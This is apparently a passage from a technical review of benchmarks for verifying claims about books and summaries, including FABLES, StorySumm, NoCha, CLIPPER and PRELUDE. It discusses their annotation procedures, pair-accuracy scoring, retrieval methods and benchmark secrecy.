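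Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which processed the books in the largest chunks, tended to give too much weight to the endings and too little to the beginnings. Readers noticed this in at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 8 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's.

Kim and colleagues left in the acknowledgements and author biographies after the story, and all the models except Claude 3 Opus sometimes treated these pages as part of the plot. One fantasy book ends with a brief mention of the author's social media accounts, and GPT-4 Turbo's summary invented an Instagram influencer, a TikTok creator and two other social media users as characters. Claim checking can catch this kind of error, although a verifier that reads the same pages might be misled too.

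### StorySumm and the errors that people miss

FABLES treats the readers' labels as correct. *STORYSUMM* tested how many errors people miss, using 96 summaries of 32 amateur stories from Reddit. The stories average 767 words, short enough for several groups to read them all. When Subbiah and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for one verdict per summary, the workers passed 97 per cent. Upwork freelancers passed 64 per cent, and the researchers passed 45 per cent.

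They then compared three more careful procedures. In the first, three freelancers judged each sentence separately. In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements. In the third, GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three other freelancers considered the list before giving a verdict. The researchers reviewed the errors from the third procedure, discarded the invalid ones, and merged the rest with everything the first two had found. Under the merged labels, 60 summaries are unfaithful.

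| Procedure | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's list | 50 | 15 |

The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence agreed closely (kappa 0.85) but missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. High agreement can therefore mean that annotators overlook the same errors. Both the freelancers and the researchers judged one summary faithful even though it says that a single man rejects and insults the heroine. In the story, one man rejects her and his husband insults her.

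Merging the labels reduced the share of faithful summaries from 63.5 to 37.5 per cent. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a summary now failed if any procedure had found a valid error. The zeros in the last column also result from merging, because the merged labels accept every error found by the first two groups. Still, each procedure found some real errors that the other two missed. If annotators miss this much in stories under 800 words, the readers in FABLES, who mostly worked alone on whole novels, probably accepted some unfaithful claims.

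The choice of labels also affects how good a verifier seems. Subbiah and colleagues tested a rater modelled on FABLES, in which GPT-4 checks each claim and fails the summary if it rejects any of them. Against the sentence-by-sentence labels, the rater's balanced accuracy was 67 per cent and the researchers' was 69, so it appeared to match them. Against the merged labels, it scored 65 and the researchers 86. The second comparison favours the researchers, because their verdicts went into the merged labels, but the first clearly overstated how close the rater was to them. No other automatic method beat the rater's 65 per cent against the merged labels, even though the texts were very short, so length can't be the only reason that claims about fiction are hard to verify.

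Ambiguity is another problem. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same dataset and classified most of its unfaithful claims as open to interpretation. In one story, a beam of light carries off the narrator and "strange figures" appear, and the summary calls them aliens. Some annotators accepted this as the obvious reading, while others objected that the story never identifies the figures. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote claims to remove ambiguity, agreement between annotators rose by 21 percentage points. Summaries written by people had the same problem. All three annotators agreed on 76 per cent of the claims in these summaries, compared with 73 per cent in the models' summaries, a difference that could be due to chance.

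### FABLES with newer verifiers

In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) built FABLES+, a new version of the dataset, from 22 of the books. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote new summaries using the same merging procedure, so FABLES+ tests newer verifiers but not newer summarisers. Of its 734 claims, 14 per cent are not fully supported, including partly supported claims, which Kim and colleagues had left out of their tests.

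VeriTrail uses the intermediate summaries that the merging procedure produces and works backwards through them:

1. A language model reads the partial summaries that went into the final one and selects every sentence that bears on the claim.
2. It decides whether these sentences support the whole claim.
3. If they do, it moves to the texts from which those partial summaries were made, and repeats the first two steps.
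4. If they do not, it either rejects the claim at once or continues with all the texts one level down, depending on a setting.
5. In the end it reaches the book itself, unless it has already rejected the claim.

If the partial summaries support a claim but the book does not, the model probably introduced the error when it wrote those summaries. The method can therefore locate errors as well as detect them.

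| Verifier | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were right | Supported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops at the first rejection | 87% | 44% | 83% | 85% |
| VeriTrail, always continues to the book | 71% | 76% | 96% | 84% |
| GPT-4o with 15 retrieved passages | 70% | 40% | 83% | 77% |
| MiniCheck-7B, best score over large pieces | 60% | 30% | 78% | 69% |
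| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 31% | 34% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book | 18% | 68% | 99% | 58% |

Retrieval beat reading the whole book here, the opposite of the result in FABLES. But the 15 passages had up to 2,048 tokens each and could together cover about a quarter of an average book, whereas the retrieved passages in FABLES covered about 1 per cent. The retrieval method also searched by meaning instead of shared words, and used a different model from the two whole-book tests. These differences mean the two experiments don't show whether retrieval or whole-book reading is better in general.

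VeriTrail's lead seems more reliable. In a test on six of the books, Metropolitansky and Larson replaced its sentence selection with an ordinary search for similar passages, and the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 77 per cent to 67 per cent or less. Much of the improvement apparently comes from having a model read the text in small portions and pick out the relevant sentences. This cost $0.90 to $1.20 per claim with GPT-4o, not far below the $1.65 for a human label, but $0.09 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

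The method still makes incorrect inferences. One claim was that a character called Charlie is eager to reunite with her husband, Harry. The evidence showed only that she was looking forward to seeing Harry, but the model inferred from her excitement that they were married.

### Checking against one passage

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to avoiding the need to know the book. Its framework, HAMLET, divides 16 recent novels into passages of 4,000 tokens. For each passage, GPT-4o lists facts at three levels: the main theme, the points that support it, and the details. It then writes two questions about the passage, one on its meaning and one on its plot. The model being tested reads the whole book and answers each question with a short summary, which GPT-4o compares with the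 list of facts.

This measures omissions, which FABLES could study only through readers' comments. The table shows the range for six models from 2024.

| Facts included in the answer | Questions on meaning | Questions on plot |
|---|---|---|
| Main theme | 76–90% | 77–95% |
| Supporting points | 43–54% | 43–64% |
| Details | 11–27% | 15–38% |

All six models left out most of the details, and they left out more when the passage came from the middle of the book. A low score for details isn't necessarily a failure, because each question has about 27 facts and a good short answer would omit many of them.

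HAMLET's test of faithfulness is less convincing. GPT-4o checks each sentence of the answer only against the passage the question was based on, which makes the task much easier. GPT-4o's verdicts matched experts' labels 91.6 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for crowd workers and 52.9 per cent for an existing metric that used the full text. But the model being tested has read the whole novel, and a sentence that draws correctly on another chapter would count as unfaithful. The comparison with experts would reveal this problem only if the experts had looked beyond that passage.

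The results fit this concern. Deng and colleagues rated 45 to 64 per cent of sentences as faithful, depending on the model and the type of question. For answers about plot, the rate was only 27 per cent among sentences that matched none of the listed facts. They take this as a sign that models invent material when they stray from the key facts, but some of those sentences may accurately describe other parts of the book.

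### Newer summarisers

More recent models have produced better prose but have not clearly caught up with people on faithfulness. In a 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. Averaged over five datasets, including one of very long documents, the human summaries scored between 0.17 and 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness than those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than people on coherence, the quality that BooookScore measures.

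These ratings are not comparable with the percentages in FABLES because they apply to whole summaries and don't show how many claims were wrong. *STORYSUMM* also found that crowd workers can miss most of the errors even in summaries of very short stories.

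## NoCha: true and false claims about whole novels

The readers in FABLES judged claims written by a model, whereas for NoCha, readers wrote most of the claims and knew the right verdict in advance. They wrote the claims in pairs, one true and one false, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both correctly.

### How readers wrote the pairs

Karpinska and colleagues recruited 18 freelancers and five volunteers who had read recent books. Of the 67 books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, and the other four are classics such as *Little Women*. The books range from 49,000 to 336,000 tokens. For each pair of claims, a reader wrote a true one and a false one that differed in a single respect, and explained what made the second false. In about 30 per cent of the 1,001 pairs, a language model supplied one claim and the reader wrote the other. The readers produced six to ten pairs an hour,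 but found it much harder to think of good ones after the first 10 or 15 for a book.

One pair on the NoCha website is about the mystery novel *The Tainted Cup*, in which an expert called Nusis examines a "reagents key" from a wooden chest. In the true claim, she cannot work out what type of portal the key opens, while in the false claim she can. The reader explained that Nusis fails because the object is a cure for a poison, not a key.

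One model rejected both claims. It was right about the false one, but it rejected the true one on the grounds that the key did not come from the chest. It did not raise this objection to the false claim, which mentions the same chest. The model would score 50 per cent if each claim counted separately, but NoCha scores the two as a pair and gives it no credit.

The true claim is debatable. The prompt requires the answer "false" if any part of a statement is false, and the claim mentions a portal that does not exist. A very strict verifier could reject the claim for that reason, though the one in the example did not.

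New books reduce the risk that a model answers from memory. Other researchers have used old novels and checked for memorisation by asking questions without supplying the text. Karpinska and colleagues consider that check too weak, because a model that cannot answer without the text may still benefit from having seen the book in training when it is given the text. Changing the characters' names does not solve the problem either, as they found that GPT-4 Turbo could recognise novels from extracts with altered names.

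Because the claims are scored in pairs, a model gains nothing by favouring one answer, and a model that reaches a correct verdict by misreading the book will often get the other claim wrong. The true claim also makes the false one easier to check, since a reviewer can see what the writer changed. But a model could still earn credit by recognising implausible claims without reading the book.

Two of the researchers each spent about 160 hours reviewing the claims and settling cases that looked subjective. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also leaves NoCha with few of the vague or half-right claims that made FABLES difficult. Real summaries contain many such claims, so a good score on NoCha would not show that a model can judge them.

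### Pair accuracy

A model that always answers "true" gets 50 per cent of the claims right but 0 per cent of the pairs. Random guessing gets 25 per cent of the pairs right.

Accuracy on single claims limits pair accuracy but does not determine it. Suppose a model checks 100 pairs and is right on 75 of the true claims and 75 of the false ones. If its 25 errors on true claims and 25 errors on false claims fall in the same pairs, it gets 75 pairs right. If they all fall in different pairs, they spoil 50 pairs and it gets only 50 right. If the errors are independent, it gets about 56. In general, if *t* is the accuracy on true claims and *f* the accuracy on false ones,

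t + f − 1 ≤ pair accuracy ≤ the smaller of t and f

(The lower limit is zero if t + f is less than 1.)

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give another useful relation:

average accuracy on single claims = pair accuracy + ½ × share of pairs with exactly one right verdict

One study used paired scoring for logic puzzles about the order of people in a line, presenting each puzzle in two equivalent wordings. On the longest puzzles in the study's main test, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5 per cent correctly in the original wording, but only 56.8 per cent correctly in both wordings. Paired scoring can therefore expose unreliable answers in tasks unrelated to books.

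GPT-4o's results on NoCha are close to these numbers. It correctly judged 77.5 per cent of the true claims and 75.9 per cent of the false ones, but it judged both claims correctly in only 55.8 per cent of the pairs. The table divides the pairs by outcome, using counts from Karpinska and colleagues. All the results date from 2024.

| Model | Both right | Accepted both claims | Rejected both claims | Both wrong |
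|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 22% | 20% | 2% |
| GPT-4o with 50 retrieved passages | 50% | 16% | 30% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49% | 33% | 15% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 14% | 42% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-4o with 5 retrieved passages | 28% | 5% | 62% | 4% |
| Command R (simple prompt) | 22% | 52% | 22% | 4% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

GPT-4o gave the same verdict on two contradictory claims in 42 per cent of the pairs. It almost never got both claims in a pair wrong, so its errors were spread over nearly as many pairs as possible. Its pair accuracy is therefore close to 53 per cent, the lowest possible with that many errors.

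Karpinska and colleagues stress that no open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) beat random guessing. That is true of the pair scores, but it makes Command R look worse than it was. Command R accepted 74 per cent of the true claims and 56 per cent of the false ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. It was right on 59 per cent of single claims. Its pair score fell below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing because it usually gave the same answer to both claims in a pair, most often "true". A pair score that low can therefore reflect a bias towards one answer and does not show that a model understood nothing.

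Pair accuracy also doesn't separate accepting false claims from rejecting true ones, a difference that matters to someone checking a summary. Claude 3 Opus had a higher pair accuracy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it approved 35 per cent of the false claims, while Sonnet approved 17 per cent. However, Sonnet rejected 45 per cent of the true claims.

To measure human accuracy, Karpinska and colleagues had new readers of six of the books check 152 claims. The readers agreed with 148 of the labels, which gives the human score of 97.4 per cent for single claims. The paper also reports agreement on 72 of 76 pairs, or 94.7 per cent, but it describes only two disputed pairs, which would make it 74 of 76. On either count, people were far more accurate than every model tested in 2024.

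In one of the disputed pairs, the second reader misremembered whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, a detail the book mentions once. In the other, the person who wrote the claims confused *The Great Gatsby* with its film. The researchers then rechecked all the claims about the classics. The new novels had no film versions to cause the same mistake.

### The 2024 results

The scores in the table are not fully comparable because the models attempted different books. The longest ones did not fit in GPT-4o's context window, and Google's two Gemini models refused about 48 per cent of the requests, probably for copyright reasons. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models judged, GPT-4o scored 58.2 per cent, Claude 3 Opus 50.8 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.3.

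On almost the same set, GPT-4o scored 51.0 per cent when given 50 retrieved passages. A word-matching search selected the passages, which covered 17 per cent of the book on average. This is a fairer test of retrieval than the one on FABLES+, because the same model judged the claims with and without the whole text. GPT-4o scored about seven points higher with the whole book, but with retrieval it still matched Claude 3 Opus with the whole book. Retrieval also allowed GPT-4o to attempt all 1,001 pairs.

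With only five passages, the model rejected both claims in most pairs. A strict verifier should reject a claim when it finds no support, but here the search had usually missed the evidence. The score improved with more passages mainly because the model accepted 66 per cent of true claims instead of 34.

GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on the standard needle-in-a-haystack test at 128,000 tokens, but got only 40.2 per cent of NoCha's pairs right.

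Scores also varied by genre. The six commercial models averaged 56.4 per cent on historical fiction, 46.8 per cent on contemporary fiction and 38.8 per cent on speculative fiction, such as fantasy. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on general knowledge when a story is set in the real world, whereas a fantasy novel has its own rules. The speculative books were also the longest, at 148,000 tokens on average, but length can't be the whole explanation, since the models did better on the historical books than on the shorter contemporary ones.

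### How much of the book a claim needs

Karpinska and colleagues had four of the annotators label the *evidence scope* of 121 pairs from eight books to find out how much text a reader needs to judge a pair.

| Evidence scope | Share of pairs | Six commercial models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| One passage of up to about four paragraphs | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
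| Evidence spread across the book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The last two columns give pair accuracy. As one would expect, the models did best when a sentence or two was enough to judge the claims and worst when the evidence was scattered. But only 15 of the 121 pairs are in the sentence group, and the 59.8 per cent comes from six models attempting those same 15 pairs, so one or two unusual pairs could change it noticeably. Each annotator also labelled different books, so nobody checked whether another reader would have sorted the pairs into the same groups.

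The 47.9 per cent figure is partly due to how the researchers combined the labels. Annotators labelled each claim separately, and the researchers then gave each pair the wider of its two scopes. Among the true claims alone, 38.0 per cent needed evidence from across the book, and 43.8 per cent needed one passage.

An example from *How to Solve Your Own Murder* shows why claims are hard to verify when the evidence is scattered. The claim is that Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child. In the scenes set in 1966, the father could be either of two men. Much later, in the present day, John confesses to being the grandfather of the child's daughter, which means he was the father. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim because the text never names the father outright. It correctly described the doubt in the 1966 scenes but did not connect them with the confession.

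Models also had trouble when a short text was enough to check a claim. Karpinska and colleagues used four collections of short pieces, in which each claim concerns one piece. They gave the models either that piece, which averaged 8,500 tokens, or the whole collection of 81,000 to 129,000 tokens. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo dropped less, and the Gemini models were fairly stable. The claim and its evidence were the same in both cases, so the extra text must have caused the drop. But no model did especially well even with the single piece, so length accounts for only part of the difficulty.

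### Faulty explanations

Under NoCha's main prompt, models must give a short explanation before the verdict. Three of the researchers read the explanations for seven books they knew and looked for mistakes in the explanations that came with correct verdicts.

| Model | Explanations with mistakes |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 13 of 77 (17%) |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 69 (22%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 of 46 (28%) |
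| GPT-4 Turbo | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27 of 41 (66%) |

Some of the mistakes in GPT-4o's explanations are serious. One false claim is that a narrator gives no hints about how the first victim dies until chapter 11. GPT-4o correctly rejected it, but cited a bloody handprint and a dripping weapon in the prologue as the hints. The prologue mentions these only as typical features of mystery novels, and the victim dies of poison. The real hint is a remark that the idea for the book came "from a drink". In another explanation, GPT-4o quoted a sentence that does not appear in the book.

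A model's explanation may not show how it reached its verdict. Claude 3 Opus often gave its answer in the first sentence, before any reasoning, and in a pilot test its accuracy was the same whether or not it gave an explanation. Someone who uses a model to check a summary should therefore look up the passages the model cites, even when the verdict seems right.

Thai and Iyyer, who both worked on NoCha, later built a test of whether a model can find evidence in a literary work, a skill that true-or-false verdicts don't measure. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, the model receives the whole work and a piece of criticism with one quotation missing, and has to supply the quotation.

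### CLIPPER

People who have read a new novel can write only a few good pairs of true and false claims about it, far too few to train a model on. In *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) instead had language models write claims about 479 out-of-copyright books averaging 90,000 tokens.

The obvious method is to give a model the whole book and ask for pairs of claims. When they tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 26.9 per cent of 52 claims were free of faults. CLIPPER compresses the book first:

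1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes an outline of each chapter, with five to seven major events and a list of characters. The outlines for a book total about 8,700 tokens.
2. GPT-4o summarises the whole book in about 600 tokens.
3. Claude picks two or three events from the outlines and writes a true claim, a false version of it, and reasoning that cites the relevant chapters. Half of the claims combine events from several chapters, and half use a single chapter.
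4. Claude removes duplicates, and GPT-4o checks the remaining claims against the outlines.

The share of faultless claims rose to 83.3 per cent, in a sample of 66.

| Fault | Written from the whole book | Written from outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid claim or pair | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning cites the wrong chapters | 28.9% | 4.6% |
| Gives away where the evidence is | 15.4% | 0% |
| Duplicates another claim | 17.3% | 3.0% |

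Most of the improvement is in citations and duplicates. The share of invalid claims hardly changed, and each figure represents only six claims. An error in an outline could also produce a wrong label that the final check would miss, because GPT-4o compares the claim with the outline, not the book.

Pham and colleagues trained three small models on 16,000 of these claims, together with the full text of the books. The table gives pair accuracy.

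| Model | CLIPPER's own test | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 27.9% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 76.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 51.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 73.9% | 32.4% |

After training on CLIPPER's data, Llama gained 48 points on CLIPPER's test but only 16 on NoCha. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the claims. CLIPPER's claims come from events important enough to appear in an outline, while NoCha's readers can write claims about small details or things the book only implies. The books in CLIPPER's test were new to the trained models, but the same pipeline wrote both the training and test claims.

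There are other possible reasons. The false claims in CLIPPER's test all come from Claude, so training may have taught the models to recognise how Claude alters a claim, much as classifiers learned to recognise FEVER's negations. Testing the trained models without the books would show how much this helped. Book length may be another reason, since CLIPPER leaves out books of more than 128,000 tokens and NoCha includes them.

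Some of the gain on NoCha may not come from better reading either. Llama initially scored below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, probably because it favoured one answer, and correcting that bias alone could have raised its score. Its later score of 32.2 per cent was only seven points above chance.

Training on longer texts seems to help. A related 8-billion-parameter model reached 75.0 per cent on CLIPPER's test and 32.3 per cent on NoCha after training on whole books, but only 63.0 and 24.1 per cent when its training claims came from stories of about 740 tokens. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same model on only one kind of claim. Single-chapter claims worked better than multi-chapter ones, even on multi-chapter test claims. The researchers suspect that small models can't learn much from the harder examples.

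In the errors the researchers examined, the trained Qwen model still accepted more false claims (97) than it rejected true ones (37). The false claims it accepted most often changed an event or swapped one character for another.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led the NoCha leaderboard with 67.4 per cent, according to Pham and colleagues. That was almost 12 points above GPT-4o's original score, though the two models were not tested on exactly the same claims. NoCha's web page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, describes a November 2024 update that added 164 pairs from 13 more books. The best models have improved greatly since early 2025, so o1-preview's score is now a poor guide to their performance.

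Results on NoCha's public sample are even less informative. It consists of 63 pairs about the four classics. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o these claims without any of the text, and it judged 80.2 per cent correctly. With retrieved passages, it judged at most 73.8 per cent correctly. They conclude that language models have "largely conquered" the sample. That seems fair, but the models may have done it by remembering famous novels or recognising unlikely claims. The 80.2 per cent also counts single claims, and accuracy on pairs could be as low as 60 per cent.

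PRELUDE is designed to make memory less useful. Language models wrote 795 short *prequels*, each describing something that might have happened to a character before the book begins, and people who knew the books well judged whether each was consistent with the story. In one prequel, Eustace Scrubb from the Narnia books is born in London, which contradicts a single detail in the novel that places his birth in Cambridge. In another, the priest Faria from *The Count of Monte Cristo* goes to India to study medicine. The annotators judged this inconsistent because he never shows any medical knowledge in the novel.

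Whether a prequel is consistent with a book is a different question from whether the book supports a claim. A prequel that the book never mentions counts as consistent if nothing in the book rules it out, but it would not count as supported in FABLES or NoCha. To call a prequel consistent, a careful reader has to consider everything the book tells about the character. This is why Yu and colleagues estimate that 88 per cent of the cases need evidence from more than one place. Their figure counts every case except the 94 that a single detail contradicts.

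The best model on PRELUDE in August 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a macro F1 of 65.1, while people scored 81.7 on a sample of 100 cases. The model had no text from the books and relied on what it had memorized. Adding 20,000 tokens of retrieved passages lowered its score to 60.7 but raised GPT-4o's from 57.8 to 62.9. None of the main tests supplied a whole book, so the scores do not show how well models can read one.

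Yu and colleagues also checked the reasoning in the best runs on the same sample. About 69 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were right, but only 43 per cent were both right and based on sound reasoning. For people, the figures were 82 and 79 per cent. The problem of faulty explanations, which Karpinska and colleagues found in 2024, evidently persisted a year later.

Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2026) use no human labels in *Too Long, Didn't Model*. They gave forty novels of different lengths to seven models from early 2025 and asked for a plot summary, every character's last known location, and the amount of time that passes in the story. They then compared each model's answers for the whole novel with its chapter-by-chapter answers. For novels of more than 64,000 tokens, the two sets of answers increasingly disagreed, although some models could accept a million tokens or more.

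The method is inexpensive and works on any novel with chapters, but it measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that makes the same mistake both times scores well. The chapter-by-chapter answers can also be the less accurate of the two. In a novel with flashbacks, for example, adding up the time that passes in each chapter can count the same years twice.

Fiction.liveBench varies length more directly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 36 questions about 30 stories from a site for amateur writers. Each story comes in several lengths, from the original down to a version cut nearly as short as possible while keeping the key details. If a model answers correctly on the short version and fails on the long one, the added text is the likely cause. But with only 36 questions, a single answer changes the score at any length by almost three percentage points.

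LC-Eval, which includes a claim verification task, is much larger than NoCha, with 7,903 samples across four tasks. Jubair and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that it was a serious challenge for the models of the time. But its claims come from model-written summaries, so, like CLIPPER's, they are probably more often about major events than about the small details found in NoCha.

Three tests from 2026 are also relevant, although they ask questions about novels instead of checking claims. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions correctly when given the right chapter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175. With ordinary retrieval, both answered only 17.6 per cent correctly. A retrieval method built around characters and events raised this to 90 per cent for Opus and 84 per cent for Gemini. Opus had helped to vet the questions, so its score with the right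 chapter is less impressive than Gemini's. When one chapter contains the answer, the main obstacle now seems to be finding that chapter.

*Beyond Linear Context* (2026) tested a small model (9 billion parameters) on thirty novels. With the paper's own retrieval method, accuracy on individual books ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with a median of 53 per cent. Most alternative methods differed from that method by only two to four points on average. NoCha has about 15 pairs per book, and models with different context windows attempt different books. If accuracy varies this much between books for larger models too, a gap of a few points between two models on NoCha may depend mostly on which novels they attempted.

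*SagaScale* (2026) is a set of questions about novels that average more than 250,000 tokens. It has the same limitation, because each model is tested only on the books that fit in its context window. Most of the 12 models had difficulty with texts of this length, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did well.

These results suggest that current models can judge most claims that depend on one passage, if they find it. Claims that depend on scattered scenes, or on something not being in the book, are probably still harder, and models can reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. Most of these scores come from models that were current in 2025, so it is uncertain how far the strongest models of late 2026 still fall short.

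### Keeping the test private

Karpinska and colleagues have released only the pairs about the classics, because the new novels are under copyright and developers could train on the claims, deliberately or by accident, if they were public. The GPT-4o result on the public sample shows that a score can mean little when the books are familiar.

Keeping the claims secret does not stop models from learning about the books. A novel from 2023 had few reviews and plot summaries online when the 2024 models were trained, but it may have thousands by now, and its text may also be in the training data. Models could eventually know it as well as *Little Women*. NoCha therefore needs new books regularly, and its developers have promised to add them.

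New material can also be familiar to a model. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) estimated that models already had relevant knowledge of 17 to 29 per cent of freshly collected fact-checking claims. That knowledge raised macro F1 by up to 11 points and changed the ranking of models. A new novel is less likely than a news story to repeat something old, but the latest book in a series shares its characters and setting with the earlier ones.

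The dataset is also not completely private. To test a commercial model, the researchers have to send the claims and the book to the company that runs it and rely on that company not to train on them.

The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the labels. When Seo and colleagues audited public benchmarks, they found enough wrong and ambiguous labels to change the ranking of verifiers. The confusion over *The Great Gatsby* shows that NoCha's writers can make mistakes too, and the second readers checked only 76 of the 1,001 pairs. Outsiders also have to ask the team to test a new model on the full set. The team pays for the tests and has invited donations of API credits. Running Claude 3 Opus on the whole set cost about $3,350 in 2024.

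Secrecy still seems the better choice for a benchmark of this kind, because a leaked test can't be repaired, while a small number of wrong labels mostly lowers every model's score a little. But the developers could reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by letting a few outside readers audit the private pairs under an agreement not to share them. They could also publish older claims, without the copyrighted text, whenever they replace them with claims about new books. Other researchers could then check the retired labels and see which kinds of claim the models had got wrong.
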